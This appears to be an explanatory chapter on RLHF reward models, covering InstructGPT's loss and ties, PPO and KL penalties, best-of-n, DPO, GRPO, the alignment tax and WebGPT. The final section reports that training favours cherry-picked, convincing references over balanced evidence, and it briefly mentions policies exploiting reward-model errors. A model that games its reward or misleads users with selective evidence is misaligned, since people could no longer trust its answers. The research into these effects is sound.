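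The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model, but according to an appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets. These included ARC (school science questions), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage) and RACE (reading comprehension from English exams). Ouyang and colleagues write that this was mostly for historical reasons, and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. Fine-tuning on exam questions thus made little difference to how well the model predicted the contractors' rankings. Since those rankings contained few such questions, the result doesn't show whether the fine-tuning would help a reward model recognise correct answers.

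The reward model was trained for one epoch, which is a single pass through the training data. With more epochs, the validation loss quickly got worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at $9 \times 10^{-6}$ and fell gradually to a tenth of that value. Changing it by up to 50% made little difference. Meta also trained its reward models for one epoch after finding that longer training could cause overfitting. Lambert describes training for one epoch as the most common practice.

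### What to do with ties

Because OpenAI dropped tied pairs, the InstructGPT reward model learned nothing from them. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues kept ties and treated them as half a win for each side. If $d$ is the score gap, the loss for a tied pair becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

WebGPT's loss on a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal. If the contractor in the earlier example had tied B and C, whose scores differ by 0.5, WebGPT's method would push the scores together with a gradient of 0.12 on each. Under InstructGPT's method, only the other pairs would affect the gap.

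In principle, ties can show which differences between answers don't matter. Suppose contractors often call two answers equally good when one is simply longer. Training on these ties can teach the reward model to ignore length, and discarding them loses that information. However, a contractor may also record a tie because they were in a hurry or couldn't tell which answer was right, and then the model shouldn't be trained to score the two answers equally.

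Some developers don't let annotators declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) required annotators to choose unless both answers were too bad to compare, so that they would look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs. In 22% of cases, their opposing preferences cancelled out to an average of about zero, and the researchers excluded these pairs from training. The forced choices also revealed preferences that ratings had missed. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

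### How well the score predicts people's choices

A reward model could match its training labels by learning the habits of particular contractors. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They held out each group in turn, using three random seeds each time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%.

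Guessing would give 50%, so the drop of 2.8 points is small compared with the models' improvement over guessing. The whole team evidently shared most of the preferences the models had learned. But all five groups came from the same pool and had the same screening, instructions and training, so the test gives little evidence about people outside that pool.

The accuracy of 72.4% is also close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other. That is near the limit for any model only if the disagreements came from pairs on which the contractors were evenly split. If about one contractor in six dissented on every pair instead, a model that always picked the majority's answer would be right about 84% of the time, so the reward model could have been much more accurate.

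Average accuracy also hides large differences between easy and hard pairs. In *Llama 2*, annotators rated how much better the preferred answer was. On Meta's own test set, the reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the annotator 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated it significantly better, 67.5% when it was better and 60.9% when it was slightly better. When the difference was negligible, they agreed 54.7% of the time, not much above chance. As Meta's chat models improved, a growing share of pairs fell into this last group because both answers were good. Average accuracy can therefore fall because the answers have become harder to tell apart, even if the reward model is no worse.

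Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the gap between two scores is the right size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the gap is 2, the reward model should choose correctly 88% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that their models were more accurate when the gap was larger, but their accuracy didn't perfectly match the predicted curve. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

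OpenAI used the reward model score not only in reinforcement learning but also to choose the final SFT models, since it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. It trained the SFT models for 16 epochs because longer training improved both their reward model scores and people's ratings, even though validation loss began to worsen after one epoch.

### Changes to the loss since 2022

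When annotators also record how strong a preference is, a developer can build this information into the loss. Meta did so for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

With a margin of 1, a pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, and its push rises from 0.27 to 0.50. *APLOT* (2025) shows that the push stays strong until the gap exceeds the margin and then fades. Meta tested a small margin, from 0 for negligible preferences to 1 for the strongest, and a large one, from 0 to 3. Average accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. On the clearest pairs, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one.

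The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, especially when it was large. *Llama 2* warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements shrank with scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler use of the strength labels, which was to train only on pairs where one answer was labelled better or significantly better.

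Another option is to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference. A strong preference with a weight of 3 counts as much as three copies of the same pair, but the loss doesn't require any particular gap between the two answers' scores. HelpSteer2-Preference compares this scaled loss with the other two, using the same 6,766 training pairs for each. The comparison uses RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

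| Loss | Overall | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The scaled loss had the best overall result, but the standard loss did best on reasoning, which tests whether the model can tell correct mathematics and code from incorrect. Some of these differences may be noise. But strength labels would plausibly help less on reasoning, because people judge how much better an answer is by more than whether it is correct.

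The same study trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings without using any comparisons. It scored 93.0, about the same as the best of the three comparison-trained models. Training this ratings model further with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information.

Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried several losses meant to widen the score gap between preferred and rejected answers, but the standard loss consistently did best. They credited much of their reward model's success to carefully selecting about 80,000 training pairs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) tested margins that adapt to each pair. These raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.68% to 71.95% on one benchmark and from 77.69%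 to 78.34% on another.

The right weights are also unclear. The HelpSteer2-Preference researchers used 1, 2 and 3, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a version with 1, 3 and 10. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls all such numbers arbitrary because none of these losses includes a model of how people decide between "slightly better" and "much better". It proposes ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, which can learn from the data how large a score gap each label implies. This is a sounder basis for using strength labels, but the small and inconsistent gains so far suggest that the choice of loss matters less than the choice of pairs. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that none of the modifications had become standard practice.

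## How the score steers the model during reinforcement learning

OpenAI turned the reward model's scores into changes in the policy's token probabilities with PPO, a general-purpose algorithm from 2017.

### One training iteration

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. The prompts came from a pool of about 31,000, so each prompt appeared roughly eight times. Ouyang and colleagues split the episodes into 500 iterations of 512 each.

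Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy generates an answer of up to 1,000 tokens. The reward model assigns one number, say 1.5, to the prompt and finished answer, and the episode ends. Only the last token receives a reward from the reward model, which *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes as the norm for language models. The reward model gives its score at the end-of-text token, but some answers reach the length limit without one. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summarization system gave these answers a fixed reward of −1, which would also have encouraged the policy to finish within the limit.

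The next step is the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. For each token $y_t$ of the answer, the program compares the policy's probability with that of a frozen copy of the SFT model and subtracts

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the SFT model gave the word "scatters" a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the penalty is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. A token that has become less likely adds a small bonus. Summing the log ratios over each answer and averaging over the answers the policy writes gives the KL divergence from the SFT model, which is never negative. If an answer is now 22,000 times as likely as under the SFT model, its log ratio is 10 and its penalty is 0.2, so a score of 1.5 leaves a reward of 1.3.

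Whether 1.3 is good depends on how well the policy usually does on this prompt. PPO estimates this with the value function, which takes the prompt and the answer up to some token and predicts the reward still to come. OpenAI initialized it as a copy of the reward model so that its predictions would be informed from the beginning. A token's advantage is the reward that follows minus the prediction. In an example from Lambert, an answer receives a reward of 0.73. The value function predicts 0.45 early in the answer and 0.73 at the end, so the advantage falls from 0.28 to 0. Most implementations refine this with generalized advantage estimation, which also accounts for how the prediction changes from one token to the next.

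PPO uses a value function to turn one score for a whole answer into a separate signal for each token. The signal is only as accurate as the value function's predictions. When a calculation goes wrong in its third line, PPO can single out that line only if the value function has learned that such lines lead to low scores. Otherwise, PPO reinforces or discourages the correct and incorrect lines together.

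Finally, PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function limits $\rho_t$ to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, it stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, it stops below 0.08. If updates for other tokens have pushed it in the wrong direction, it still contributes fully. OpenAI split each batch into eight minibatches and used each one once, so every ratio was 1 at the first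 update and clipping could only matter in the other seven.

Clipping restrains the change within one batch, but the comparison point moves with every new batch. Over 500 iterations, only the KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point. The complete objective for InstructGPT is

$$E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

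The last term, with $\gamma = 27.8$, rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI added it to repair damage that the first part of the objective had caused.

### The policy that would maximise the objective

Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

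$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, here the SFT model. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

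Solving for $\pi(y)$ leaves a factor that is the same for every answer. Its value follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

Suppose the SFT model can give three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.718 and 0.2 × 7.389, or 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.793, gives the new probabilities.

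| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Dividing by $Z$ cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, even if the constant differs between prompts. The scale of the scores still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.02, for example, therefore means little unless we know how widely the scores vary.

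The formula also multiplies the reference probability, so an answer that the reference model can't produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference model can produce.

### Why real training stops short

With $\beta = 0.02$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In theory, the optimal policy would almost always give the answer with the highest score, even one that the SFT model would write once in $10^{20}$ attempts. PPO can't find such an answer because it learns from the answers the policy writes, and InstructGPT's training produced about eight per prompt. A developer can't calculate the optimum directly either, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000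 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens.

The updates must also be small. Without the pretraining term, OpenAI's runs with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters diverged when the learning rate exceeded about $8 \times 10^{-6}$. The formula sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, but an update can't, because it changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt.

Developers also choose to stop. OpenAI found no benefit in training its 1.3-billion-parameter model for more than 256,000 episodes. The final policy therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$. The penalty still had a clear effect. Labelers' ratings were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with either no penalty or a $\beta$ of 2. (Whether the penalty stops a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors is a separate matter.)

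In a reference reset, the developer makes the current policy the new reference model and continues training. In theory, solving the problem $k$ times with resets is the same as solving it once with $\beta/k$. In the example above, applying the $\beta = 1$ formula twice gives exactly the $\beta = 0.5$ row. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets and a lower $\beta$ led to matching scores from the reward model. But the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which a theory of the optimum alone can't explain.

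### Best-of-n: using the score without training

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the SFT model generates $n$ answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning for WebGPT. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no value function, and only the order of the scores matters. However, it requires $n$ answers for every question, whereas reinforcement learning is done once.

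Choosing the best of several answers also changes the probability of each answer, so best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference model, even though no weights change. The standard expression for it is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, imagine ranking everything the model might write by score and giving each answer a position $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). For an ordinary sample, every position is equally likely. For the best of $n$ samples, the density at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

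$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model is 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, so best-of-n can't move very far from the reference model with a practical amount of compute.

The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, which assumes that no two samples have the same score and that the same answer practically never appears twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expression, which many papers present as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The better output's probability can rise only from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without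 limit as $n$ increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

With the three answers above, best-of-64 almost always returns C. The true divergence is 1.61 nats, about half the 3.17 that the expression gives. The expression is a good approximation when $n$ times the probability of the chosen answer is far below 1, which is usually the case for an essay but often not for a short factual answer. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on "What is the capital of France?", the expression was already well above the true value at around 20 samples. Comparisons that rely on it therefore tend to overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n.

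Best-of-n is also close to the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, at least in small examples. For the three answers, best-of-4 has a mean reward of 1.53 and a true divergence of 0.56 nats. The optimal policy with $\beta = 0.75$ reaches the same reward at 0.53 nats. Beirami and colleagues found a similarly small difference in their own example.

Best-of-n can beat a single sample from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n = 4$, because all $n+1$ answers come from the same model and each is equally likely to score highest. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, and people may prefer the chosen answer less often.

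### The alignment tax

Training InstructGPT on the reward model's scores made it worse at some tasks that GPT-3 could already do, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Performance fell on DROP, the test of counting and arithmetic, and on French-to-English translation. It also fell on SQuADv2, where the passage may not contain the answer to the question, and on HellaSwag, where the model must choose which of several continuations of a text makes sense.

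The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU both measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer. "PPO" was trained without the pretraining term, and "PPO-ptx", which became InstructGPT, was trained with it.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
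| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Part of the loss may only be a change of form, since a correct answer in a full sentence matches a two-word reference poorly. On DROP, most of the drop had already happened in the SFT model. When the prompt included worked examples, that model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it had evidently kept the ability. The PPO model scored only 27.8 with the same help. On SQuADv2 with examples, it scored 52.0, against 65.9 for the SFT model and 69.8 for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have done damage that showing the model the expected format didn't undo. (The comparison is approximate, because PPO started from a separate SFT model, which OpenAI had trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in.)

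To fix this, OpenAI kept training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. For every episode, it added eight passages from GPT-3's original data and multiplied their gradients by $\gamma$. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward model's scores fell somewhat as $\gamma$ rose, but labelers' ratings hardly changed. The added text doubled the training time. With only four passages per episode, the model's predictions of pretraining text often still got worse during training.

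PPO-ptx recovered only some of the lost performance. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but without worked examples it trailed on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. With examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9) but still trailed on DROP (33.3 against 35.3) and translation (36.8 against 39.9). Longer training also brought some of the losses back. When OpenAI doubled the number of training episodes for the small model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them.

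A larger KL penalty would have been simpler than mixing in pretraining text, and OpenAI tried raising $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times the normal value. Results on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Using GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the SFT model made little difference. The larger penalty probably failed because it applies only to the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly constrain how the model handles a French sentence or a DROP passage, and a large penalty mainly prevents the policy from learning from the reward model. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, and training on it preserves those abilities directly.

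### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers. This accuracy is enough for best-of-n, because a reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best sample. PPO also requires scores that differ enough across the answers the policy is likely to write.

A simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per answer shows why. Ignoring the KL penalty, the push on an answer's parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's mean reward:

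$$\pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

In the three-answer example, the mean reward is 0.7 and the pushes are −0.35 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.26 for C. Suppose a second reward model scores the answers 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. It ranks them in the same order, so it is equally accurate, but every push is a tenth as large. Multiplying its scores by ten would restore the original pushes. Rescaling isn't enough, though, if the reward model puts its widest gaps between answers that the policy almost never writes, because their low probability keeps the pushes small.

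In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, other things being equal. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and it can be fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good answer.

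They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, from only the policy's own answers to only answers by other models. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking of every answer but moved the scores closer together. After rescaling for a fair comparison, the variance of its scores was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but training with them raised the true reward, as scored by ArmoRM, considerably faster. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of these five worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores.

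After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one the researchers built to make the point, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm. With longer training, the learned reward models reached their limit sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. The policy also usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence when the reward model was more accurate.

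The source of the training pairs also mattered. Reward models that judged other models' answers well but the policy's own answers poorly were bad at training the policy. This supports OpenAI's practice of collecting most of its rankings on answers from supervised models, because those answers resemble the ones the policy writes at the start of reinforcement learning.

Because variance depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between language models. The least accurate of the four on the RewardBench benchmark had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the highest true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on a later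 benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the trained policy's quality much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. A high place on a public ranking is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will improve a particular policy.

### Removing the reward model or the value function

PPO is demanding to run because it keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Later methods omit some of them.

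Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, removes both the reward model and the value function. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

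$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios of the optimal policy are −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C, which are one point apart like the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on preference labels, as if it were a reward model, without sampling any answers.

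The equivalence holds for the ideal policy but less well in practice. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same summary comparisons in the same order. The reward implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately at all three model sizes and with every random seed. They suspect this is partly because DPO has a harder task. It has to change the probabilities of many tokens, while a reward model can change its score a great deal by adjusting its last layer. DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO gets scores for new answers the policy generates as it improves.

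Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, keeps the reward but removes the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers score 0, 1, 1 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Subtracting the mean also removes differences in the general level of scores between prompts, which PPO's value function has to learn. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish a solution's good lines from its bad ones. A related method, GSPO, applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens because the reward also applies to the whole answer.

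Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but it may learn less from a hard problem that only one answer in the group solves. Under either version, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers receive the same score. According to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), most prompts come close to this when GRPO uses verifiable rewards, because the problems are either already easy for the policy or still too hard.

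## Reward models for question answering

A reward model can learn to favour correct answers from preference labels only if the raters could tell which answers were correct. A rater who doesn't know why the sea is salty can still choose an explanation because it is clearer, more detailed and more confident than another, and a reward model trained on such choices learns to score those qualities. Developers could ask raters to research every claim, but that is slow, and judging a technical claim often requires an expert even with a search engine.

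### Truthfulness in InstructGPT

Made-up information is least of a problem when the prompt contains the source. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering questions about a passage, the answer should use only information from the supplied text. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues flagged made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers on these tasks and 41% of GPT-3's, with all model sizes pooled. The contractors who ranked the training data could also see the source text, so they probably caught many of the made-up claims.

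For open questions, OpenAI used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer should be informative as well as true, because even "I have no comment" counts as true. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both, as scored by models trained for that purpose.

| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
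|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

At 175 billion parameters, training on demonstrations added only two points on TruthfulQA, while reinforcement learning added more than forty. This is good evidence that training on a preference score can make answers more truthful as well as better presented, even though the contractors put helpfulness first when ranking the training data. However, TruthfulQA is a favourable test, because many contractors probably knew that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack but would not have known the answer to an obscure technical question.

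Ouyang and colleagues report one exception, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In the automatic scores, it did worse only when answers were judged on truth alone (29.7% against 31.2%). The same small model trained without pretraining text did far better, so the pretraining term seems to have undone most of the gain. This may be because internet text repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

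The models could also be truthful by declining to answer. When the models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 94.4% of the largest PPO model's answers were true, but only 58.8% were both true and informative. The gains did not extend to every kind of question. On QuAC, which tests models on a series of questions about one paragraph, the largest PPO model's F1 score was 34.5, against 42.6 for GPT-3. Adding pretraining text to the training data raised the score to 41.6.

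### WebGPT: judging support instead of truth

In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues changed the task by requiring the model to find and quote evidence from the web, so that raters always had a source to check. The raters judged whether the quotations supported the answer.

The questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, such as why some words count as rude. Answers run to a paragraph or more. GPT-3 worked in a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions, and replied with one command. It could search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. Quoting saved the passage with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing or reached the limit of 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the saved quotations.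 OpenAI removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from them.

A pretrained model can't use such a browser, so contractors first answered questions with it themselves. They produced 6,209 of these demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model answers, which took about 10 minutes each. OpenAI used around 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward models and the rest to test them. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

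In a full comparison, the rater read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well each claim was supported. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. In reaching a final verdict, they were told to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then to any additional helpful information. OpenAI later gave nearly the reverse order of priorities to the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data.

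The reward model was trained only on the raters' final verdict of better, worse or equal. The researchers also tried training it to predict the more detailed annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. They argue that raters can judge whether a claim is supported more consistently than whether it is true. Their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors, although the two projects differed in their questions and in how they counted ties. The agreement rate therefore does not clearly show that the extra work made the labels more consistent.

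In the best system, the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations researched and answered each question 64 times, and the system kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. The researchers credit this result to the human comparisons used to train the reward model, because a model that only imitates the contractors should not do better than 50%, though it might if it made fewer mistakes than they did.

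Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. OpenAI removed the citations and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues trust this comparison less than the one with demonstrations. Raters had trouble checking facts without references, and the two kinds of answer differed in style. Some Reddit answers were also low-effort or aimed for simplicity, which the raters weren't asked to reward.

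On TruthfulQA, 75% of the best model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. (People scored these answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's.)

### Why picking the best answer beat reinforcement learning

OpenAI used the same reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and to train a model with PPO, and compared both methods with the model trained only on demonstrations. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and single answers from the PPO model 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, where a one-point gap means a 73% preference, these win rates correspond to gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32. Combining the two methods brought little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

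Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. Best-of-64 uses much more computation for each question. Web searches are also unpredictable, and best-of-64 lets the system visit many sites and choose an answer after seeing what it found. The reward model had mostly learned from answers by supervised models and best-of-n sampling, so its scores may have been less reliable for PPO's answers. PPO also needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of sampling many of them.

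The distances from the starting model fit the third explanation. OpenAI stopped PPO for the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per episode, whereas best-of-64 reaches at most 3.17. PPO had moved much further toward outputs of which the reward model had seen few examples, and it still won less often than best-of-64. Much of PPO's apparent advantage over imitation disappeared once the researchers had tuned the imitation baseline properly.

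Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4. If both trends held, a reward model would have to be more than 20 times larger to match the gain from doubling the comparisons. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by 0.13 points, enough for it to be preferred about 53% of the time over a model trained on half as many.

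### Evidence chosen to convince

The researchers point out a weakness in having raters judge whether references support an answer. The reward depends on whether the rater finds the references convincing, so training favours convincing references even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A rater who sees three quotations for a claim can't tell from them that ten other pages contradict it.

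Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it relied on an unreliable source and replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". They expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggest debate as one remedy, with models looking for evidence both for and against a claim.

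The WebGPT paper suggests that its model invents less than GPT-3, but it does not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. Most of the errors it reports were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. Citations make such errors more dangerous, since an answer with references looks authoritative and users may not check it.

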